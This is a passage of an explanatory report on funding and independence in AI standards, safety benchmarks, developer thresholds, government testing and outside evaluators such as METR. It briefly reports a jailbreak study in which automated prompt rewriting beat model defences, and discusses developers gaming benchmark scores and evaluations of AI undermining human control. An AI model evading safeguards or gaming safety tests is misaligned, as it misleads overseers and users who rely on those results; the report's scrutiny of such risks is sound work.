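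Karen Yeung, a professor at the University of Birmingham, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy, want the Commission to take over some of this work, according to the university's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. Standards bodies would continue to write standards that mainly make products compatible or set minimum levels of health and safety. Where a standard affects fundamental rights or is politically divisive, the Commission would preside over the drafting of "common specifications", which give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards.

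They argue that well-resourced companies can currently shape standards to suit their commercial interests, with too little public scrutiny. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, had earlier also suggested common specifications, and a benchmarking institute to take up questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers inadequately.

The AI Act already allows common specifications as a fallback when standards are late or inadequate. Yeung and Shaw would make them the normal route for contested subjects. In February 2026, the Commission had no plans to write any. It preferred to support JTC 21 and perhaps issue guidance to fill the gaps, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment.

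CEN and CENELEC defended their process in a statement attached to the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman. They said that any interested party can comment during the enquiry, and that they had done more than usual to inform the public about AI standards, including through a website and the inclusiveness newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. Hallensleben, the committee's chair, argues in *Generative AI and international standardization* (2025) that standards are legitimate because all relevant stakeholders take part and decide by consensus, although he accepts that there are limitations in practice. He described one of those limitations when he told Corporate Europe Observatory that large corporations usually have more resources than non-profits.

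Common specifications would make taxpayers the main funders of drafting and make it much easier to find out who wrote the text. But the Commission would still need to learn from companies how their systems fail, and a dozen officials can review drafts but may be too few to write them. Governments would also gain influence, because a committee of national representatives votes on common specifications before the Commission can adopt them. When such a committee voted on the road test for diesel cars in 2015, it made the limit more lenient than the Commission had proposed.

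## Who pays for AI safety benchmarks and government testing, and who sets the pass marks?

A standard such as EN 18286 can require an AI provider to manage risks without specifying how safe a model has to be. Measuring safety takes a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. AI companies help fund some of the best-known benchmarks, and governments have begun to pay for their own. But most benchmarks produce a score without setting a pass mark. Where a pass mark exists, an AI developer has usually chosen it for its own models.

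### Scores that nobody has to pass

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. In 166 of them, or 79%, the main or only result was the share of answers that fell into one of two categories, such as harmful and harmless. The categories apply to single answers, so they don't set a pass mark for the model. If a model gives harmful answers 3% of the time, somebody still has to decide whether 3% is acceptable.

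That decision requires information the score leaves out. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by how often real users make that kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 4.9% of hateful requests, which were also nearly three times as common. By this method, the model would give about one bad answer on self-harm and about seven hateful answers per 100,000 queries. But a bad answer on self-harm may do far more damage, so the rarer failure could still be worse. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished between degrees of harm, and only 14 of those came with principled reasons for where the lines were drawn.

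People who build benchmarks often don't know what follows from a bad score. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five of them for *Between Rigor and Reality*. One said that a bad score had no clear consequences, and that companies often publicise safety benchmarks as part of a PR campaign. Those who worked in industry based important decisions on internal tests, user logs and attempts to break the model, not on published benchmarks. The interviewees were few and recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, so their answers can't be generalised to the whole field. If they are typical, however, a company that helps to pay for a public benchmark has little reason to dispute how strict it is, because a bad score would have no clear consequences.

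A company can still gain from influencing a score. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, launched an index of how well AI agents find and fix software vulnerabilities. It combines three benchmarks, some of which came from industry partners. The launch partners included IBM and NVIDIA, which both make AI models. A partner that makes models could contribute tasks that suit them and rise in the ranking without loosening any threshold.

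### How AILuminate grades a model

Unlike most benchmarks, AILuminate turns its score into a grade. MLCommons, a consortium that develops benchmarks for the AI industry, publishes it. The official test gives a chatbot 12,000 hidden prompts in each language, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards such as violent crime, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction. A group of AI models then classifies each response by whether it violates the rules.

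According to the technical paper *AILuminate* (2025), the score is the percentage of responses that violate the rules. The top grade depends on that percentage alone, but the others depend on the ratio in the table, which is the tested model's score divided by a reference score. The reference comes from small models that anyone can download, with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). MLCommons takes the two that do best on the test and uses the worse of their two scores.

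| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of responses violate the rules |
| Very Good | Ratio of 0.5 or less |
| Good | Ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | Ratio of at least 1.5 but below 3 |
| Poor | Ratio of 3 or more |

A model's grade can therefore change although the model stays the same. Suppose a chatbot gives 240 violating responses to the 12,000 prompts, a score of 2%. Its grade depends on the small models available at the time:

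| Scores of the two best small models | Reference | Ratio for the chatbot | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% and 4.5% | 4.5% | 0.44 | Very Good |
| 1.0% and 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.25 | Good |
| 0.6% and 0.8% | 0.8% | 2.5 | Fair |
| 0.4% and 0.5% | 0.5% | 4 | Poor |

The best small model is equally safe in the first two rows. Only the runner-up's safety differs, and that changes the chatbot's grade by one level.

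An advantage of this method is that the grades can become stricter without a committee vote, in which a firm could oppose the change. The paper predicts that small models will become safer, which would tighten the grades. The drawback is that the grades measure safety only against what the industry already achieves, so some models would earn Good or better even if every model on the market were dangerous. The paper points out that at least two small models will always earn such a grade, because the reference model has a ratio of exactly 1 and the other one does at least as well.

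The fixed limit for Excellent, 0.1% violations, will eventually need review too. Very Good requires a violation rate of at most half the reference rate, so once the reference rate drops below 0.2%, Very Good becomes harder to reach than Excellent. For example, if the reference rate were 0.15%, a model with 0.09% violations would qualify for Excellent, even though its rate is 0.6 times the reference and would earn only Good by comparison.

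Scoring errors also affect the grades. MLCommons designed the scoring software to miss as few bad responses as possible, so it wrongly flags many acceptable ones. The paper argues that these errors mostly cancel out because they also affect the reference models, but they can still move grades towards the middle. Suppose false alarms add one percentage point to every score. A model with a true score of 1.8%, against a reference of 1%, should get Fair. The software would record 2.8% against 2%, a ratio of 1.4, and the model would get Good. A much safer model with a true score of 0.4% would also get Good, instead of Very Good.

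MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* says in one answer that a grade of Good corresponds to a "competitive level of safety" and in another calls it the "minimum acceptable level of safety". Developers don't have to reach Good before releasing a model, but a buyer who reads the second answer would reasonably treat Good as the pass mark.

### Who pays for AILuminate

Members fund MLCommons. Companies with at least 500 employees paid a $90,000 joining fee and $90,000 a year, according to MLCommons' *Get Involved*, which also announced an increase from June 2025. Smaller companies paid an $18,000 joining fee and $18,000 a year. Academics join for free and can get voting rights. Large charities and government bodies paid as much as large companies but got no vote.

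AILuminate also has its own sponsors. Google said it would join other companies in funding the testing platform, according to Maginative's *MLCommons Forms Working Group to Develop AI Safety Benchmarks*. MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability* shows that the organisation's president is a Google engineer. People from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI have taken part in the working group behind the benchmark, alongside universities and research organisations such as RAND and SaferAI, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*.

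The group is more open than a European standards committee in that anyone can join without paying dues. But according to the technical paper, the benchmark had no public comment period, whereas a draft European standard goes through a public enquiry.

None of this shows that members influenced the grade limits. The paper explains that MLCommons wanted grades that reflect the best small models available, but it does not record who proposed ratios of 0.5, 1.5 and 3, what alternatives the group considered or whether any company objected. One way to look for influence would be to check whether the group chose the limits before or after it tested its sponsors' models. If it already knew that a sponsor's main product had a ratio of 1.45 when it chose 1.5, for example, outsiders would have good reason to ask for the minutes. They would have much less reason for concern if the group chose the limits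 before testing any models.

Companies' influence over which results appear is better documented. For the first release, MLCommons selected the developers of greatest public interest and let sponsors choose to be included, but developers could also opt out. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, which reports results in French, names models from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA that qualified for testing but have no published results, because the companies prohibited their inclusion or asked MLCommons to omit the results. Only three systems have published grades, one Very Good and two Good. A reader could easily conclude that chatbots are safe in French, but the worst performers may have opted out. MLCommons does at least name the companies that opted out, which vehicle approval authorities could not do because carmakers that expected a rejection withdrew first.

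Developers can also take an online MLCommons practice test, which uses the same scoring software as the official test and closely predicts its result. A company can therefore keep improving its model, or just its score, until it expects a good grade. Carmakers rehearsed the official emissions test in much the same way, but they knew the exact driving cycle, while the official AILuminate prompts are hidden. MLCommons prohibits developers from publishing practice results under its name and can permanently ban those that raise their scores without making their models safer.

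In response to concerns about conflicts of interest, MLCommons says that its directors have a legal duty to its mission, its process is open, and several outside companies write the prompts. It also sees "little to no long-term incentive" to cheat. This last argument is weak because a company about to launch a product may care more about the short term. Outside prompt writers are a better safeguard, although MLCommons, which is funded by its members and sponsors, decides what they write about.

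The choice of what to test probably matters more than the grade limits. AILuminate simulates ordinary users with bad intentions who send a single message, and leaves out skilled attackers who adapt their approach to a particular model. In an early study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval used software that rewrote prompts to get past a model's defences, and the success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. A grade limit that seems demanding for ordinary prompts could be impossible to meet under that kind of attack.

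MLCommons has since drafted a separate benchmark for such attacks, known as jailbreaks. The draft results focus on models that anyone can download and don't name them, in line with its policy for benchmarks under development. Companies therefore get public grades only on the easier test. Withholding the names may be fair while the method is unproven, but it would be hard to justify once the benchmark is finished.

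The grades may soon matter more. In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme that would turn benchmark results into a risk label for buyers and managers. The programme is backed by Google, Microsoft, Qualcomm and the accounting firm KPMG. MLCommons argues that standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 cover procedures but do not specify the measurements needed to show whether a model's risk is acceptable. If buyers demanded a label of Good or better, the ratio of 1.5 would become a commercial threshold, and the companies behind the programme would have a much stronger interest in where it is set.

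### FrontierMath and access to the questions

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It has no pass mark and does not test safety, so its funding could not have made a threshold more lenient. The dispute about it was over who had seen the questions.

OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems in the FrontierMath math benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It has the questions and solutions for all but 50, which Epoch AI holds back. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of FrontierMath, far more than any earlier model. The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, because a non-disclosure agreement had prevented Epoch AI from saying so earlier. Most of the mathematicians who wrote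 the problems had believed that only Epoch AI would use them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that the organization should have pushed harder to be open, especially with the mathematicians.

OpenAI made only a verbal promise not to train its models on the problems. A commenter on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post that drew wider attention to the complaint, urged Epoch AI to get the promise in writing and offered to bet that OpenAI would refuse. The Decoder reported that Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's result was accurate but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on a held-out set of problems that it was still developing.

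Fifty hidden problems can reveal only fairly large distortions. Suppose a model solves 40% of 250 problems that its developer has seen. If it solves only 20% of the hidden ones, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. If it solves 30%, the gap could easily be luck, because a score on 50 problems has a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

The web page for Epoch AI's benchmark now states that OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI says it approached several possible funders because hard problems are expensive to produce. Nobody has shown that OpenAI misused its access. Errors in the problems may have distorted the scores more than any misuse did. In June 2026, Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

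The same arrangement would be more worrying for a safety test. A developer that had seen the 1,000 dangerous requests in a test could train its model to refuse exactly those, and the model would pass without becoming safer. The written limit would stay the same, but the test would no longer measure what the limit was meant to control. A funder can avoid this suspicion by paying for a test without receiving the questions.

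Outsiders can't check hidden questions for mistakes or bias, though, and secrecy may not always make scores more meaningful. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of AI developers, evaluators and customers. Keeping benchmark questions private brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks, but moved them further apart on a few. The simulation depends on many invented settings, so this result is a reason to check for the effect but isn't evidence that it happens.

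### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

The thresholds with the greatest practical effect are in developers' own safety frameworks, which describe abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company would then require. AI companies began publishing these frameworks in September 2023. Twelve companies had published one by the end of 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

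Most of these thresholds are described in words. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model could meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI chooses tests that might reveal this ability, runs them and interprets the results. Outside evaluators sometimes take part, but the developer normally sets the threshold, controls the testing, decides whether the model has reached the threshold and pays for the whole process.

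If a model would earn $100 million a month and stronger safeguards would delay it by two months, a finding that it had crossed the threshold would cost the company $200 million. No committee of outside experts shields the decision from that financial pressure. But the company would also suffer most from the lawsuits and public anger if its model helped someone carry out an attack.

A few thresholds are numerical. In August 2025, xAI said that it would release a model only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 requests for restricted information. It also required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that measures how often a model lies under pressure. xAI, rather than the researchers who built MASK, chose that limit. Many people would find it very loose, but outsiders can see it and object. They would find it much harder to object to a phrase like "meaningful help", which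 a company can interpret strictly or leniently.

Developers have also judged their own models strictly, at their own expense. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 even though it had not established that the model needed them. OpenAI did the same that July with an agent that might have crossed its threshold for biology. Both companies called this a precaution. But about a week before Anthropic first had to meet its security requirements, it narrowed them so that they no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It is sometimes worth changing a requirement that proves unrealistic, but a company will reach that conclusion more easily when it is paying for its own compliance.

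Laws have so far left most of these choices to developers. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "state of the art" risk-modelling methods without defining them, and that experts have not agreed on what they are. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, but does not specify how strict the thresholds must be. Setting standards is difficult partly because a general-purpose model can fail in ways that nobody has listed. By contrast, engineers can estimate how often a nuclear plant will fail because they know its components and most of the ways they break.

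The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body funded by its member companies, hasn't set a common threshold for them, lenient or strict. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023. Its 2025 brief compares ways to define thresholds, such as by a model's abilities or by the risk it creates, but leaves the level to each company. Competition law may be part of the reason, since rivals that agree on when to hold back a product risk accusations of collusion.

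### What happens when a rival is less careful

Several frameworks allow a company to relax its safeguards if competitors don't match them. These clauses have become broader over time:

| Framework | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state, and in consultation with governments |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Lower safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent protection; Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate |
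| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Google DeepMind's adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Lower safeguards after a rival's risky release, if OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Separate lists of what Anthropic will do alone and what it recommends for the whole industry |

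The last change, in February 2026, was the largest. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Under the new version, it would delay development only if it believed that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

The companies reason similarly that if a rival has already released a model that can help make a weapon, a second company protects hardly anyone by holding back. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense when competitors were "blazing ahead".

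These arguments are serious, and even a developer with no investors might accept them, but accepting them lets the least careful company influence everyone's threshold. If each developer may add up to 10% to the existing risk, and five in turn release models that add the full 10%, they all comply but the total risk rises by 61% (1.1⁵ = 1.61). OpenAI's condition that the overall risk must not meaningfully increase is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself would judge whether the condition was met, while it had a product waiting for release.

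Meta's framework of February 2025 built the comparison into the threshold by reserving the highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Once a rival's model could enable the same scenario, Meta's would no longer be unique, so Meta's limit could loosen as rivals' models became more dangerous, without anyone revising the document. The reference in AILuminate also moves with other companies' models, but its grades get stricter when those models become safer.

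The clauses respond to competition, which a company would face even if a foundation paid its safety team, so developers' funding of their own frameworks doesn't explain all of this. But a developer that needs revenue from each new model to pay for the next would lose more by stopping, and so has more reason to conclude that its rivals have left it no choice.

### Public money for testing

Government laboratories don't sell AI models, so they have no product to protect. In the United States, the main one is CAISI, the testing centre at the standards agency NIST. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It would take the annual dues of 111 large MLCommons members to match that amount.

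In June 2026, a committee of the House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because he couldn't yet say how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove a cap on the number of technical experts it could hire. At an illustrative $300,000 a year per expert, including equipment, $10 million would pay for 33 people and $100 million for 333. The authorisation would only set a ceiling, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

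The British government gave its institute, now called the AI Security Institute, an initial £100 million in 2023. This was over ten times CAISSI's allocation for 2026, though it covered more than one year. A laboratory with less money can run fewer trials and is more likely to miss a rare failure.

Government testers also need access to models. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI examine models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). Taxpayers pay the staff, but the companies provide the models under negotiated agreements. A testing centre might worry that publishing a harsh verdict would make a developer less cooperative next time. There is no public evidence that this has softened a result, and access also lets officials test models that outsiders would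 never see.

Politicians have had a more visible influence on which dangers the laboratories test for. When the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In July 2025, the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risks. OpenAI and Anthropic have since renegotiated their agreements with CAISI to fit the plan's priorities, Claims Journal reports. These changes narrowed the range of harms that publicly funded testers are likely to measure, though they did not loosen any numerical limit.

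NIST is also building tests that developers can't study in advance. In July 2026, it introduced the AI Technology Evaluation, which will use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Public money makes this easier because NIST doesn't need to offer a sponsor early access to the questions.

### DualChem, a government test built by a company

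Governments sometimes need companies to build the tests for them. DualChem, which appeared in October 2026, is the first benchmark from an agreement between CAISSI and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers and governments. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. For example, an answer explaining how to synthesise a substance might help a materials scientist or a poisoner.

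Scale tested about 30 models. They typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. The researchers found no tendency for models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, although they had expected one.

These scores don't have an obvious pass mark, because a model that gets 67% right is a better chemistry tutor than one that gets 50%, but may also be more useful to someone planning harm. A government could instead set a minimum refusal rate, such as 95% for questions that experts rate as high in risk and low in benefit. It would then have to decide how much inconvenience to legitimate chemists was acceptable. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said that the government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

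The division of work limits Scale's influence. According to Fenkell, the government chose chemistry, while Scale contributed its experience in building evaluations. Under this type of agreement, a federal laboratory can contribute staff and equipment but cannot pay its partner, so Scale presumably bore its own costs. It may hope to recover them later, since Fenkell also said the company could easily build such tests in any other field the government cares about.

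A supplier with that ambition wants officials to find its tests useful, which gives it no reason to be lenient. But Scale also counts AI developers among its customers, and Meta bought a 49% stake in it in 2025, so Meta partly owns a company that helped write a government test for models like Meta's. There is no sign that these ties affected DualChem, but its questions are secret, so outsiders can't check whether they favour any developer. CAISSI could reduce the doubt by running the test itself and having chemists with no ties to developers review the secret questions.

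### Measurement without a limit

Neither CAISI nor the British institute has so far set a threshold that a model must meet before release. CAISI's agreements let it assess models and help make them more secure. When the British government founded its institute, it said the institute would not be a regulator. Both can tell a developer that a model has a dangerous ability, but the developer decides whether that ability crosses a threshold in its own framework and how to respond.

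This division protects the institutes from one kind of pressure, because a developer has less to gain from influencing a laboratory that can't fail its product. It also means that companies still set the pass marks, even when governments pay for the tests. If a government laboratory finds that two companies' models can each complete 40% of the steps in a cyberattack, one company may class that result as dangerous under its own framework and the other may not, yet both can truthfully say that the government has tested their model.

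## Who pays the outside evaluators and auditors of AI developers?

An AI developer that sets its own safety thresholds can still let outsiders check whether its models have crossed them. Companies, foundations and governments all pay for such checks. Evaluators also need a developer's permission to test its unreleased models, so a developer can influence an evaluator it has never funded.

### Contracts, donations and free tokens

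Outside evaluation of leading models usually happens when the developer either agrees to give an evaluator access or commissions and pays for the work, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). In both cases, the developer largely controls what the evaluator examines and what the public learns. Kalkar and colleagues also cite reports that developers have withheld details of their models and demanded results at very short notice. Some of these researchers work for organisations that carry out or promote AI evaluation, so they would gain from a larger market for it.

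METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, normally works by agreement and without a fee. It gets most of its money from donations and has a small contract with the European AI Office. Its funding policy is unusually strict, as it has never accepted money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, who may own shares in their employers. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. That is seven times what Congress gave the US government's testing centre for 2026, although donors may spread their payments over several years.

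METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers, which let it use their models without paying. It could afford to buy a lot of tokens for models that are on sale, but a developer can refuse it access to a model that isn't.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) rates grants and free credits differently. A grant gives the evaluator control over its resources until the money runs out, while free credits give it only partial control because the provider can withdraw them. Among the 12 African evaluation projects in the study, teams that designed their own tests but relied on other people's infrastructure were never more than partly independent. This follows partly from the paper's definition of independence, which requires that a team be able to test a model adversarially without risking its access. The result is evidence that dependence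 is common, but it doesn't show that dependence changed any evaluator's verdict.

Critics also object to non-financial ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Refusing a developer's money removes the most direct reason to please the developer, but it doesn't answer this objection.

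### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that they would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges points out that Anthropic could revoke METR's authority at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

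The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a large consulting firm. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses and testing their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluation.

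Anthropic announced that it will pay Accenture directly for its work, but said the money should come from pooled or government sources (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Neither source exists yet, so for now the company being assessed is paying its assessor.

Accenture could survive losing Anthropic as a client. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture in fees, that would be $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But the managers of the new evaluation practice would have far more to lose than the firm as a whole, and they would decide how to word an awkward finding.

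Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it has good reason to want dangerous faults found. But if a harsh verdict led Anthropic to withdraw a model, the withdrawal could disrupt Accenture's own work. Accenture also earns money by helping other businesses adopt AI.

In October, Anthropic also gave a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio as an evaluator and mentions early talks with Hugging Face and others.

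In the same announcement, Anthropic says that independent evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic pays Accenture and lets METR use its tokens, computers and desks. Whether either counts as dependent is a matter of how much it would lose if Anthropic, which also set the criteria, ended the arrangement.

### The dispute over publication

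Kalkar and colleagues say that disagreements about publishing findings already threaten the evaluators' independence, and cite a Reuters report of 13 October about a fight over what is made public. Two days after that report, Anthropic announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company has no veto over METR's conclusions but can require some redactions.

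METR has published assessments under several different sets of terms:

| Assessment | What METR saw | What the developer could control | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on four developers, early 2026 | Internal models and non-public evidence | Which non-public evidence METR disclosed | METR left out some unflattering claims |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Whether METR published, and every part of the text | No redactions, minor changes of wording |
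| Assessment of AI-driven research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Extensive non-public data | Disclosure of non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

On paper, Anthropic had the most control over the October review, because it could have blocked publication entirely (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). It used none of this power, but the review was fairly light, and the reviewers had seen only Anthropic's own report. In November, METR had better terms and much better access, but lost far more of its evidence to redactions. When an evaluator sees more confidential information, the developer has more to remove, so the number of redactions alone is a poor measure of independence.

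The November terms did include one useful safeguard, which let METR tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) therefore describes much of the missing evidence in general terms. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but outsiders can't judge whether each redaction served that purpose.

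Secrecy matters more in AI than in an established field such as accounting. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control. Companies don't make standardised claims about this risk that an auditor could confirm or reject. Readers can usually trust an accountant's signature because the profession agrees on how to count money. With AI, experts may need to see the evidence themselves, and the evidence is the part of an evaluation most likely to be confidential.

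METR has still published findings unfavorable to Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from an Anthropic model automating research was very low, but judged that the company's report did not contain enough evidence to show this. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. METR's opinion did not bind Anthropic.

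Some evidence also suggests that evaluators soften what they write because they need companies' cooperation. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's first joint risk report, and METR says that they had no editorial control. Yet METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, contested redactions only when it had strong reasons, and offered participants a "silent exit option", which presumably lets a company drop out without publicity.

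METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a weak claim can be good practice. But it mentioned these choices because they might have favoured the companies. None of the companies was paying METR, so a rule about fees alone would not have prevented these choices.

### What the American laws require

Legislators have begun to turn these voluntary arrangements into law. Some of these laws use the term independent verification organisation (IVO) for a body that the state licenses or designates to judge AI systems. The table follows Kalkar and colleagues' account of the position in October 2026.

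| Measure | Status | Who must undergo assessment | Who approves the assessor | What the assessment covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026, audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers, every year | No authority specified | Catastrophic risks |
| California SB 813 | Law since September 2026 | Nobody | Government Operations Agency | Safety and risk |
| California AB 1405 | Law since September 2026, registration by 2029 | Nobody | Same agency keeps a register | Not specified |
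| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law since May 2026 | Nobody, voluntary pilot | Department of Consumer Protection | Risk standards set by the state |
| Federal FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in July 2026 | Very large frontier developers, every six months | Department of Commerce | Catastrophic risks |

Kalkar and colleagues don't mention a common fund in any of these measures, so the developer would presumably pay its assessor and also choose it, at least from an approved list.

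Illinois is the only state in the table that requires an audit. Its auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier developers. The second condition probably rules out shares, loans or other business with developers but allows audit fees, since otherwise no auditor could charge a developer for the audit. On that reading, an auditor could earn most of its income from one developer and still qualify.

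It is also unclear how strict the pass mark will be. If the state sets no limit, an auditor may have little to compare a developer with except the developer's own framework. Suppose one company promises to hold back any model that helps novices make a biological weapon, while another promises to do so only if the model helps experts. The same model could put the first company in breach but not the second. Such audits would encourage developers to promise less as well as to keep the promises they make.

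Under California's SB 813, organisations earn designation as assessors by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers do not have to hire them, and can decide whether a favourable verdict would be worth the cost. If the checks are weak, voluntary assessment could lead to the same adverse selection as TRUSTe's privacy seal did.

Connecticut's pilot offers companies a more valuable benefit. The state can select up to five IVOs, and a company verified by one of them can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. This is weaker than the presumption of conformity that comes with a European harmonised standard, but it also makes a favourable verdict useful in a legal dispute. A company choosing among five assessors would have reason to look for the most lenient, but the state sets the risk standards, which should leave the assessors less room to differ. A bill introduced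 in Ohio would give IVOs more room by letting each one choose which risks to assess.

At the federal level, the FRONTIER AI Act would put the Commerce Department in charge of licensing assessors and ask the government's testing centre to develop evaluation frameworks and standards. Public officials could then influence both who assesses a model and how. The bill has only been introduced, so Congress may change it or never pass it.

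An earlier federal discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. That might persuade more organisations to take on the work, since a small evaluator couldn't pay for the damage from a major cyberattack. But it would also remove one of the few financial reasons for evaluators to be strict. Under such a rule, TÜV Rheinland would probably have owed nothing to the women with PIP breast implants.

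Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress that would have the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Kalkar and colleagues object that such thresholds put developers' priorities ahead of common, smaller harms. If the threshold applied to each incident separately, 20 incidents that each killed ten people would not meet the 50-death minimum, even though 200 people had died in total.

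### Self-assessment and notified bodies in Europe

The EU's AI Act relies much more on companies checking themselves. Under Article 43, as adopted in 2024, the provider of a high-risk system for hiring, education or credit scoring carries out its own conformity assessment. It checks its quality management system and technical documentation, then declares that the product complies. No outside assessor has to approve this, though public authorities can investigate later.

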